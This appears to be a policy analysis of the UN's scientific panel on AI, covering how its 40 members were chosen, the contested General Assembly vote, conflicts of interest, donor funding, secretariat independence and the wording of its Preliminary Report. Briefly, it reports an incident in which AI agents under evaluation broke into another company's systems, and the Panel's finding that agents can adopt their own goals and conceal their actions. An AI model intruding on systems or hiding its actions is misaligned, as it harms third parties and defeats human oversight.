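The ITU, UNESCO and ODET reviewed the applications. Guterres called this an independent review in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. It was independent of governments but not of the UN, since ODET is part of the Secretariat that Guterres heads. The same three organisations also staff the Panel's secretariat and help run the Dialogue.

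This step makes it harder for governments to hand out seats, because a government that wants its candidate on the Panel has to persuade the Secretary-General's office and cannot simply trade votes with other governments. But it also gives a great deal of power to one official, who depends on governments for money and cooperation. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can also veto a candidate for Secretary-General.

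The Secretary-General may also have his own plans for the Panel. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a reporter asked Guterres about AI in Gaza. He replied that he hoped the Panel would clarify what was happening with the weaponisation of AI, a subject the 2025 resolution excludes.

Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told journalists that candidates were chosen for their recognised expertise, and that geographical and gender balance also played a part (UN News, 2026). The UN's FAQ repeats the resolution's criteria but does not explain how the reviewers weighed expertise against balance, how many people they shortlisted, or which of the 40 members governments had nominated. Unsuccessful applicants and governments therefore have little basis for judging whether the choice was fair.

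### The vote of 12 February 2026

Guterres announced his list on 4 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly voted on it eight days later, after the United States requested a recorded vote. UN Press' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (Paraguay and the United States), with 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The remaining 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

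Those 72 states did not necessarily object. Delegations miss votes for many reasons, and a state that falls two full years behind on its UN contributions can lose its vote. But the result shows that a bloc's statement is a poor guide to how each member will vote. The Group of 77 and China supported the list on behalf of 134 countries, but only 117 states voted for it, including many European ones.

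#### The United States' objection

The United States expressed its "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted". Its representative said the Panel and the Dialogue significantly overreached the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

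Newsday (2026) identified the speaker as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission. It reported her as saying that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and that the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the Panel in a "non-transparent way".

The overreach argument is hard to reconcile with the resolution, since neither body can regulate. The United States also let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. A better version of the argument is that the Panel's assessments can still lead to regulation. If the Panel finds that an American company's product causes harm, governments that want to restrict the product can cite a UN body's finding.

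On authoritarian influence, nationals of China, Russia and Iran hold four of the 40 seats, and the Iranian member works at an American university. The objection about transparency is the strongest of the three, because the UN could have explained much more about how it chose the members without identifying unsuccessful applicants.

#### The other statements

Uruguay replied for the Group of 77, which supported the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter. The Group said it had always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection, and recognised Guterres's efforts to find experts from many regions. It also described the Panel's subject as the "risks, opportunities, and governance" of AI, the wording it had sought in 2025 and governments had decided against.

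Ukraine supported creating the Panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but abstained because of Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine's representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN's *Panel Members* page confirms that Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, where he works on AI, and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

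The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose one member without withholding support from the other 39. Separate votes would have solved that problem, but they would also have let a majority remove any scientist whose work it disliked.

Several governments used the meeting to tell the new members what they expected:

- China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.
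- Iran said that the Panel must hear developing countries.
- The European Union called on members to protect the Panel's independence.
- Britain asked them to agree working procedures and publish them.
- Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting.
- El Salvador and Estonia, as Dialogue Co-Chairs, looked forward to coordination between the two bodies.

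Mexico praised the balance of the list, and regretted the vote on it.

The vote gave the members a mandate from the UN's most representative body, which they would have lacked if Guterres alone had appointed them. But it also put on record a political dispute about who should assess the science, before the Panel had written anything.

### Who the members are

The 19 women and 21 men on the Panel have 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the most that the rules allow. The members divide among the UN's regional groups as follows:

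| Regional group | Panel members | UN member states |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others (including Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United States) | 15 | 29 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 |
| African | 8 | 54 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 23 |

The Western group has 15 per cent of the UN's member states and 38 per cent of the seats on the Panel. It would have had eight seats under the equal division that the zero draft proposed for the advisers. Nationals of countries in the Group of 77 and China hold 19 seats, or just under half, although the bloc makes up 69 per cent of the UN's member states.

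These figures are based on nationality, and some members work abroad. Four of the eight African members hold university posts in Europe or North America, as do the members from Iran and from Saint Kitts and Nevis. Two members are listed as American, but eight hold or have retired from posts at universities in the United States. Members who work abroad may know their home countries well and have more freedom from those countries' governments, but they are less likely to know at first hand how it feels to do AI research without reliable computing power.

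Rahimi-Midani criticised the limits on nationality and affiliation because they could exclude leading researchers, particularly those with two nationalities or overlapping posts. The limit on affiliation has probably affected the list already, since Princeton University and ETH Zurich each have two members, the maximum allowed.

#### Employers

Most members are academics:

| Main job | Number | Details |
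|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic institutes | 28 | Includes Bengio |
| Large US technology companies | 4 | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce |
| State-owned or state-backed organisations outside universities | 4 | CSIRO (Australia), AI Singapore, Zhejiang Lab (China), Sberbank (Russia) |
| Smaller companies | 2 | CoastGIS, Multiverse Computing |
| Non-profit organisations and media | 2 | PATH (health), Rappler (news) |

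The UN lists no member as working in a ministry or a diplomatic service. But many of the academics work for public universities, and some members advise governments. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor in Tokyo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. The number of members who work for a government therefore ranges from none to a large share of the Panel, depending on whether public universities are counted. A professor at a public university may be quite free to criticise the government, probably more so than someone who manages part of a state-owned bank.

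Tony Oweke, the Group of 77's former negotiator, pointed out for the Council on Foreign Relations that four members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. He doubted that the Panel could be protected from the industry's influence. Two other proposals would have kept such people out:

- Morse and colleagues at Oxford wanted to bar anyone whom a company or government currently employs, or pays significant consulting fees. Former employees could have joined, and up to three people with ties to industry could have served in each working group.
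- The European Union has a separate scientific panel that advises on its AI law. The European Commission requires its members to be independent of any AI provider.

ICC, the business federation, had argued for including company scientists because many advances in AI come from the private sector. The argument is serious, since outsiders cannot see much of what happens in company laboratories. But the four company scientists on the Panel cannot supply that information for the whole industry. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic, for example, and employees may not be free to share what they know. Hearing companies as outside experts would give the Panel some of the same information without giving their employees a say over the findings.

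The members' disciplines are narrower in range than the subjects the Panel covers. Computer scientists dominate the Panel, which also includes a philosopher, a physician, two physicists and a specialist in children's rights. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore is the only member whose UN profile mentions economics, although the Panel has to assess AI's effect on economies. It can consult outside economists, but they would not vote on its conclusions.

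### Other ways to choose a panel

#### Nomination by governments

The UN could have let governments supply the candidates, and developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in doing so. Governments might then have taken more interest in the Panel's reports. But a researcher whose own government distrusted them could not have become a candidate, and 193 governments would have had to bargain over 40 seats.

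The European Union takes individual applications for its panel but also aims to include every participating country. Under the call from the European Commission (2025), the panel should have one to three nationals of each country, as long as a qualified person applies and the panel still covers the necessary fields. This is possible with up to 60 seats and about 30 countries. The UN Panel has 40 seats and the UN has more than six times as many countries, so most governments would have no national on the Panel under any selection method.

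#### Nomination by science academies

National academies can judge a researcher's work better than diplomats can, but they tend to elect people late in their careers and from established disciplines. They would be unlikely to nominate many people like the Panel's four assistant professors or the journalist who is one of its Co-Chairs. Some countries have no academy, and in others the government has strong control over it. Academies would be useful as outside reviewers of a shortlist, because they could point out weak candidates without controlling the whole selection.

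#### A lottery among qualified candidates

If reviewers judged 400 of the 2,600 applicants qualified and the UN drew 40 of those names at random, each qualified applicant would have a one in ten chance. Nobody could reward an ally or leave out a critic during the draw, and quotas for region and gender could keep the panel balanced.

Whoever decides which 400 people qualify would still have great influence. A lottery would also reward governments that enter many candidates. If a ministry got 20 loyal researchers into the pool, it could expect about two seats, the limit for one nationality. Any particular person in the pool would have a nine in ten chance of being left out, including Bengio, whom the UN describes as the world's most cited computer scientist.

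A lottery would therefore work best for choosing between candidates the reviewers consider equally good. It would do little to fix the present system's main weakness, the lack of information on how the reviewers reached their shortlist.

### How political selection would show

The members' nationalities give some reason to suspect that politics influenced the selection. All five permanent members of the Security Council have at least one national on the Panel, as do 16 of the 19 countries in the G20. But these countries also do much of the world's AI research, so selection on merit could have produced a similar list. Guterres also chose an Iranian who works at Carnegie Mellon University, which is some evidence that he did not simply give each government the person it wanted.

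The applications would provide better evidence. If government nominees won seats far more often than other applicants with similar qualifications, "due consideration" would in practice mean preference. The UN could publish the success rates of both groups without naming rejected applicants. It could also say which members were nominated by governments, since Ukraine has already publicly identified one.

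A fair selection could include one member from a state-owned company. But if the next list has many more people from ministries, state companies or official AI committees, and fewer who have criticised their governments, the Panel will be less separate from the people who negotiate at the Dialogue.

All 40 current terms end on 11 February 2029, so every member could be replaced at once. The zero draft would have staggered later appointments by giving its first group of experts a shorter term. The resolution does not specify whether members can serve again. If they can, those who want another term will need the support of a new Secretary-General, because Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. If the new Secretary-General replaced only the members whose findings had angered powerful governments, the rest would have a reason to write more cautiously.

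## Keeping interests, money and staff from steering the Panel

Even a well-chosen Panel can lose its independence once it starts work. Its members are unpaid, so they earn their living elsewhere. The Panel has no budget of its own and relies on donors. UN officials, some from the same offices that prepare the Dialogue, organise its meetings and help edit its texts.

Any of these people can influence the Panel without giving an order. A researcher may be less critical of a company that pays for her laboratory without anyone asking her to, and without noticing.

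### Members' interests

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution requires full disclosure of interests at nomination and afterwards. According to the UN's FAQ, members must declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

Members also have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", which covers outsiders who carry out work for the organisation. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source, according to the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The UN's *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties* (2002) set the rules for their conduct.

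The promise helps if a ministry or an employer tries to tell a member what to write. It does much less about members' own interests, because a scientist who owns shares in an AI company can tell which findings would lower the value of those shares without being instructed by anyone.

#### Who sees the declarations

Governments raised conflicts of interest on 19 June 2026, when the Panel Co-Chairs first briefed the General Assembly (transcript in United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The European Union asked how the Panel manages these conflicts in practice, and argued that organisations affiliated with Panel members should have no access to the Panel's internal discussions. The Group of 77 asked how the Panel would avoid such conflicts. Pakistan wanted safeguards because large technology companies play a big part in AI research.

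Ressa replied that interest in the Panel's work is healthy but interference is different. She listed the safeguards: members update their disclosures, confidentiality arrangements apply, support staff have limited roles, and few people can attend meetings or see documents. She said members who worry about undue influence bring it up and are transparent about it "among the panel".

Outsiders see much less. A week after the Preliminary Report came out, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden found no declarations of individual members' interests and no account of how the Panel manages them (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They called for a standing committee on conflicts of interest and for rules on recusal (a member stepping aside from a decision), neither of which was on Ressa's list of safeguards.

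The gap exists because the General Assembly left the Panel to write its own rules. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that this job falls to the Panel's two Co-Chairs and up to three vice-chairs. They therefore have to write and apply the rules that govern their own interests.

#### How other bodies do it

Tucker and colleagues compared the Panel with three other organisations that rely on outside experts:

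| Body | What happens to declarations | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each member's form in a searchable database | Each expert's declared interests |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports | Interests that bear on a particular piece of work |
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews them in confidence | That a review takes place |
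| The Panel | Members share concerns among themselves, according to Ressa | That members have a duty to disclose |

On this evidence, the Panel's system is weaker than the IPCC's, which is the most secretive of the other three. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a committee examines them, so a member who declares a problem can expect somebody to act on it.

Tucker and colleagues recommended the European Medicines Agency's approach because the Panel had warned about concentrated power in AI. But Panel members work for free, and some may not want full publication to reveal the details of their families' finances to strangers or their own governments. The Panel could publish members' employers, grants, consultancies and shareholdings, and let an independent committee review the more private information.

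Recusal matters more when the Panel writes about a single company. Its first thematic brief, in September 2026, covered an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One Panel member works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Others work for Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI and could benefit from criticism of it. The Panel announced the brief without mentioning whether any members had recused themselves.

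#### Whether forty members can keep one another honest

The Panel's working methods offer some protection. Bengio told the Assembly that members had split into seven working groups, and that all of them could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts. Ressa said any member could challenge the wording. A company employee who tried to soften a passage would have to persuade colleagues who have no stake in that company.

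Members chose the working groups where they thought their expertise would help most, which could easily place an AI company's scientist in the group that assesses the company's own products. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent editorial decisions. A member with a conflict of interest has more influence in a group that small than among all 40 members.

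Colleagues are also unlikely to notice a bias they share. Ressa acknowledged that members had felt the influence of governments and of a research field that industry largely funds. If most experts on a subject depend on company grants or computing power, criticizing each other's work will not remove that bias. The Panel would need people from outside the field in the group, and declarations that show how many of its members share funders.

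### The Byline Times investigation

Public suspicion can damage the Panel even if its members have done nothing wrong. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for study panels convened by the world's science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report no matter how competent its experts are.

On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel published the OpenAI brief, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assessed. Byline Times is a British news outlet.

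The headline attributes an acknowledgement to the UN but quotes only the word "conflicts", which alone doesn't show how much the UN conceded. An official might use the word for interests that members had properly declared, which would be routine, since the disclosure rule exists to bring them out. It could also refer to interests that should have kept somebody out of the work, which would mean the Panel's safeguards had failed.

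Even a proven tie to a donor would not show that anyone changed a finding. The OpenAI brief was severe and would have been of little use to an investor hoping to protect the company. The Panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and it also wrote that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

A severe brief does not prove independence either, because funders can want different things. An investor in a rival company might welcome criticism of OpenAI, and a philanthropist who fears that AI will escape human control might welcome a brief that takes this fear seriously. To judge whether either had any influence, readers would need to know who funded which members, what those members declared and which passages they worked on.

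Ressa had told the General Assembly in June that the Panel was not committed to any company, or even to its members' own countries. The Panel did not publish its members' declarations, so readers cannot check them against Ahmed's allegations and have to trust either the Panel or a newspaper.

### The Panel Co-Chairs' other posts

Both Panel Co-Chairs have jobs outside the UN. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment, Global Cooperation*, Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer ways to build AI. He is also a professor in Montreal and founded Mila, an AI research institute there. Ressa is chief executive of Rappler, the Philippine news site she co-founded.

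Bengio's role at LawZero matters even if the organisation makes no profit. In the Panel's announcement of the OpenAI brief, he said the incident raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". If governments and donors agree, organisations working on alternatives, such as LawZero, will find it easier to attract money and staff. He may well be right, and his research on the subject is one reason he is qualified to lead the Panel. Even so, another member could oversee passages that compare ways of training AI, and the Panel could record that Bengio left decisions about them to others.

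A different problem is that Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The United Kingdom had asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating that report. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had "relied upon" the report's synthesis and would cite it.

Scientists often assess fields they have contributed to, and it would have been odd to leave out a major review because of who chaired it. But if the same person leads both reports, a government may read agreement between them as independent confirmation when it is partly repetition. The Panel could reduce this risk by asking members who did not work on the earlier report to check its main conclusions against the original studies.

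Ressa helps to lead the Panel and is also chief executive of Rappler, whose reporter asked the last question at the press briefing on 1 July 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the moderator wondered aloud whether it was ethical for the reporter to question his boss. The question, about how to fill gaps in the evidence, was harmless. But Rappler's journalists will have to cover the Panel, and they should tell readers about Ressa's role whenever they do.

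Bengio told reporters at the same briefing that he and his fellow Panel Co-Chair are very active in policy discussions outside the UN. He said one reason for separating the Panel's work from the Dialogue's is that people distort the truth when they mix it with their preferences.

It would be unreasonable to ask Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, to stay silent about press freedom for three years. Both Panel Co-Chairs have sometimes distinguished their personal views from their Panel role. Ressa said she was not speaking as chair before she urged journalists to take the Panel's facts to the public, and Bengio introduced one of his answers to the General Assembly as his own opinion. Audiences may still miss the distinction, especially if a news report quotes the opinion without the disclaimer.

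### Who pays

In its resolution, quoted by CADE, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", so the UN had to find the money and staff within budgets it already had. Those budgets were under strain. At the July press briefing, Guterres complained that member states do not always pay their contributions in full and on time. The UN also had to give governments back "unspent" money it had never received, until the Assembly agreed on 30 June 2026 to change that rule for a trial period.

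The resolution encourages governments and others to give voluntary contributions "that are made public", such as paying for people from developing countries to travel to meetings.

In the Preliminary Report, the Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. It says that without their financial and in-kind contributions the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

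Tucker and colleagues noted that the report names the donors but does not give amounts, conditions or the split between money and help in kind. It is debatable whether this satisfies the resolution, which calls for the contributions themselves to be public. For example, Spain offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, and the Panel then met for three days in Madrid in April 2026, but the donor list does not show whether Spain contributed the use of a conference room or a large share of the Panel's yearly costs.

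They stressed that none of this is evidence of capture. But they found it awkward that a body warning about the concentration of AI power in a few rich countries and companies depends on three rich governments and a fund that grew out of technology wealth.

Their own article is an example of itemised disclosure. It says that Dignum sat on the High-level Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel, and that grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation support their laboratory. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, added that they too had received money from the Omidyar Network. Few organisations fund work on AI policy, so the Panel would have trouble finding a donor with no connection to anyone it writes about or hears from.

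#### Earmarked and pooled contributions

Donors choose what an earmarked contribution pays for, while a pooled contribution goes into a common fund that the recipient decides how to spend. Tucker and colleagues recommended pooled money, or money reserved for the Panel as a whole, so that no government's support is tied to a particular publication.

Suppose the Panel is considering five subjects for briefs but has enough money for only two. One government offers to pay for a third brief, on AI and children, and another offers to pay for a fourth, on AI in farming. Both are good subjects, and neither government asks to see a draft. But the fifth subject, the concentration of computing power, has no sponsor and has to wait. The donors have influenced which subjects the Panel covers, even though they didn't change the text of any brief.

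Governments already want the Panel to cover particular topics. In June the European Union, whose members include Germany and Spain, proposed nine subjects for briefs. The Panel can freely ignore such a proposal, but that would be harder if the proposal came with the money to carry it out.

A pooled fund is still vulnerable if one donor supplies half of it, because that donor can threaten to leave. A cap on each donor's share would help, as would pledges that cover the members' full three-year term. Donors may also give less if they cannot choose what they pay for, and the Panel may prefer earmarked money to none. Some earmarking does little harm. For instance, a grant that covers travel for any member from a developing country does not favour one finding over another.

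The Panel also needs to decide who asks for money. In his June briefing to the Assembly, Bengio called further in-person meetings vital and told governments, "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please." Minutes later, he took questions from some of those governments about the Panel's findings. The secretariat has two people for fundraising and logistics, so he could leave these requests to them.

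If donors were steering the Panel, it would probably show first in the choice of subjects. Briefs would cluster around donors' priorities, or a brief would disappear from the plan after a donor withdrew. Outsiders could spot this only if the Panel published its list of planned briefs along with the amount and purpose of each contribution.

### The people who run both secretariats

According to the United Nations (2026), ODET, the ITU and UNESCO, which staff the Panel's secretariat, also supported the first Dialogue. The UN Scientific Panel on AI named 21 people who supported its Preliminary Report:

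| Role | Number | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 4 | ODET, including its head, Amandeep Gill |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | UN University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), UN Industrial Development Organization (1), UN peace operations department (1) |

Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give the secretariat to ODET and had preferred to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together UN bodies that work on the subject. They also wanted UN staff to handle only administration and logistics, and to stay out of the Panel's procedures and the content of its reports.

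Oweke traces this distrust to money. UN bodies have overlapping mandates on AI and compete for shrinking donations. To protect their positions, they lobby governments and sometimes give advice that suits their own interests. An office that controlled access to the Panel would have an advantage in that competition.

The resolution's wording reflects part of this wish. It refers to the UN's system-wide capacities and names the Inter-Agency Working Group, but leaves the Secretary-General free to decide who coordinates the work. Guterres could therefore choose ODET, even if many negotiators had hoped he would not.

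#### What the UN promises

The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN approval. It calls the secretariat's role "enabling", but includes in that role any "substantive support" the Panel requests. This is more than the administrative role that Oweke says governments had in mind, though the Panel has to ask for the help.

The three people who edit and draft for the Panel are already partly insulated from ODET. They answer to the Panel on the content and language of its texts and to the UN University on administrative matters, so an ODET manager has no formal right to tell them how to word a finding. But they must also follow the secretariat's timelines and share their material with it, so officials who help run the Dialogue may see drafts before governments do.

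The Panel applies this arrangement only to the editing and drafting staff. It names no equivalent for the nine rapporteurs, who come from organisations with their own positions on AI. UNESCO, for example, supplied three of the nine and promotes its own Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. There is no sign that UNESCO used the rapporteurs to promote the Recommendation. In fact, Tucker and colleagues criticised the report for not building on existing instruments such as UNESCO's.

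The ITU has closer links with industry. According to Common Dreams, which cited reporting by Axios, the ITU was about to launch an AI for Good Global Commission on 8 July 2026, the day after the first Dialogue. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda were to chair it, and the members were to include Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic. Salesforce also employs a Panel member. An organisation that needs executives' goodwill has a motive to avoid embarrassing them, even though the ITU may have good reasons to work with companies and independent scientists on separate projects. ITU staff should therefore not be the only people handling a passage about those executives' companies.

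#### Helpers from members' own institutions

The secretariat's list of support staff may leave out some of the people who worked on the Preliminary Report. The list contains only people from UN organisations, but Mila announced that several members of its community had contributed to the report. They may have done anything from checking references to writing paragraphs.

Busy professors often get help from their research groups, and unpaid Panel members have more reason than most to seek it. But assistants can bring an institution's point of view into a text, and they may see confidential drafts. The European Union had asked that organisations affiliated with members stay out of the Panel's internal discussions. The United Kingdom asked how members and non-members had shared the drafting. Ressa described the drafting as collective, but neither Panel Co-Chair explained at the briefing who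 outside the Panel had taken part. Naming every contributor and their employer in each publication would answer most of the question.

#### Sharing staff without sharing drafts

There is a good case for letting the same people support both bodies. The Panel held more than 60 online meetings in about three months, which required administrative support. Oweke notes that most members are unfamiliar with UN procedure. Officials who also prepare the Dialogue know when delegates need the report and can make sure the right experts attend the right meetings. With separate secretariats, the UN would have to pay twice for much of this work while it is short of money.

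The danger is that people who run a meeting want it to go well. An official who has spent months persuading governments to attend the Dialogue may see a blunt finding about one of them as a problem to solve. They could suggest a gentler verb or ask whether a table could wait until next year. Each suggestion might be reasonable, and exhausted volunteers on the Panel, close to a deadline, might accept it without much discussion.

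Tucker and colleagues called for a clear firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because ODET has its own policy mandate. The Panel could build one and still have the same office book rooms, arrange travel and run both websites. A separate group, whose members and managers have no duties in the Dialogue, would handle unpublished text. Judging by the July list, this would affect about a dozen drafting staff and rapporteurs.

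The UN University could employ all of these staff, as it already employs the three drafters. It is still part of the UN, but it is a research body with less at stake in the Dialogue than ODET. The Panel Co-Chairs would also need a say in hiring and assessing the staff, because people tend to listen to whoever decides on their next contract.

If the secretariat weakened a sentence in a report, outsiders would find it hard to tell from the published text. The best evidence would be a change that no member had requested, made after members agreed the last draft. The Panel could make such changes visible by publishing, with the report, a log of every secretariat comment on a draft and the members' response.

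## Writing reports and briefs that inform without prescribing

The General Assembly told the Panel to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. The 2025 resolution has no rules on who drafts a chapter, who reviews it, or what happens when members disagree, so the Panel had to settle these questions while it was writing. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Britain asked them to agree on and publish working procedures.

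### The Panel's working procedures

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have published any rules of procedure. The publications menu on the web page for its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists only that brief and the Preliminary Report. A week after the Preliminary Report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, called on the Panel to explain how it assesses evidence, selects priorities and makes decisions when members disagree.

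The Panel has described parts of its method. The Preliminary Report has two short paragraphs on how members wrote it. Bengio gave more detail to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). All the members together chose the themes of the seven working groups:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
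- the economy, including jobs and development
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, capacity-building and reliability.

Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole Panel. Facilitators had no extra say in decisions. Most members attended two or three meetings a week.

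This explains how members met, but not how many of them had to support a finding for it to be included, or how they weighed a company's blog post against a peer-reviewed study.

Ressa told the Assembly that consensus "has a cost". She said that when 40 scientists must agree, they move towards a middle position, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described the report as the minimum level of the Panel's concern.

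Her word "negotiation" is a little awkward for the Panel, which exists to keep negotiation out of the science. Its members argue about what the evidence supports and, unlike diplomats, cannot commit a government to anything. But the effect on the text can be similar, because a well-supported finding may drop out if a few members hold firm against it, and readers won't know it was there.

The remark about the floor is also a problem because governments learn from it that some members have worse fears than the report contains, but get no evidence to judge those fears by. The Panel could instead print the contested finding, with a note on who disputes it and why. Morse and colleagues at Oxford wanted to let governments record their dissent in footnotes, but the idea would suit the scientists better.

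### 120 days from first meeting to publication

Panel members had 120 days between their first meeting and the release of the Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. They worked on its structure and scope at their Madrid meeting in April. The report has 58 pages and 386 references. Bengio told the Assembly that a report written this quickly could not be comprehensive, and that the first full annual report would follow in 2027.

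The Panel mentions no review by outside scientists in its account of the process. It presents the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which would come later. In June, Bengio said there might be a mechanism for consulting people beyond the Panel.

A careful outside reader would probably have caught some mistakes:

- In the executive summary, the Panel wrote that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. The chapter on the economy puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940.
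- The summary credits automated chemistry laboratories with a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. The chapters report a tenfold increase in the amount of data the laboratories produce, which is a much weaker claim.
- The chapter on governance sends readers to section 2.2 for the discussion of how to evaluate AI. That discussion is in section 2.1.

None of these errors suggests that anyone interfered with the report, and the wrong section number hardly matters. The errors in the summary are more serious because many officials will read nothing else. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. An official who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish cannot check the summary against the chapters.

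#### What the disclaimer claims

At the front of the report, the UN Scientific Panel on AI claims "full discretion" over the content and takes responsibility for it. The panel adds that the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government.

Nothing on the public record contradicts this, though the UN's diplomatic habits show in parts of the report. A map of how well AI serves different languages includes notes on the Falkland Islands (Malvinas), Kashmir and the border between Sudan and South Sudan. Such notes are routine, and the UN's mapping office helped with the report.

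The Panel is reluctant to name countries. In a box on elections, it describes three episodes in which AI or online platforms may have affected a vote, but the main text does not name the country in any of them. A footnote identifies Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election, but readers have to look for the others in the references. The Panel also does not name the company whose chatbot featured in testimony to the US Congress about a teenager's suicide.

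The Panel may have had good reasons for this, since some of the facts are in dispute and similar cases are before the courts. But elsewhere it names the United States and China as the countries with most of the world's AI computing power. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke listed the freedom to present evidence that makes governments uncomfortable as one condition for scientific credibility. If the 2027 report names countries when describing achievements but not when describing harm, readers will have reason to think members are censoring themselves.

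The disclaimer also describes the report as a "broad consensus" and states that no member is expected to endorse every point. It calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", by which the Panel presumably meant "not unanimous".

Forty people could hardly agree on every sentence in 120 days, and without a disclaimer like this one, a single member could have blocked the report. But the disclaimer would read the same whether one member doubted a statistic or fifteen rejected a main conclusion. It also lets any member disown an unpopular finding in private without saying so in public.

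### Is the report non-prescriptive?

The five passages below come from the UN Scientific Panel on AI and run from a plain finding to an explicit recommendation. The last column shows how each passage does on the earlier test of whether governments with opposite policies could both use it.

| What the Panel wrote | Type of statement | Could both governments use it? |
|---|---|---|
| US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, against 35 in China and 13 elsewhere | Finding | Yes |
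| "Realizing the full benefits of AI while minimizing its risks requires good governance" | Conditional advice | Yes, since each will call its own policy good governance |
| A "balanced approach" to governance would combine binding laws with voluntary measures | Recommendation worded as a description | Only if both accept some binding laws |
| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | Recommendation | No |
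| "The most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how systems work | Recommendation that also sets a priority | No |

The finding about AI models involves a judgement about which models were notable. But a government that wants to break up large AI companies could quote it, and so could one that wants to subsidise them.

The sentence about good governance is conditional advice of the form "if you want X, you need Y", which leaves governments free to decide whether they want X. It is acceptable mainly because it is so vague. A rule against prescribing can lead writers to produce sentences like this, which offend nobody but are no use to a minister.

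Calling an approach "balanced" recommends it without using the word "should", because no government wants an unbalanced policy. If the Panel used the word for an approach other than voluntary codes, it would imply that a government relying on such codes has an unbalanced policy.

In the sentence on legal incentives, the Panel takes a side in a dispute. Governments that share the aim of safer chatbots still disagree about whether companies need legal pressure to build them. In the same passage, the Panel wrote that banning minors from generative AI would hinder useful applications in education and health care, and would not protect adults. These are real drawbacks, but the Panel did not weigh them against the harm to children that a ban might prevent, so only opponents of a ban can quote the passage to support their position.

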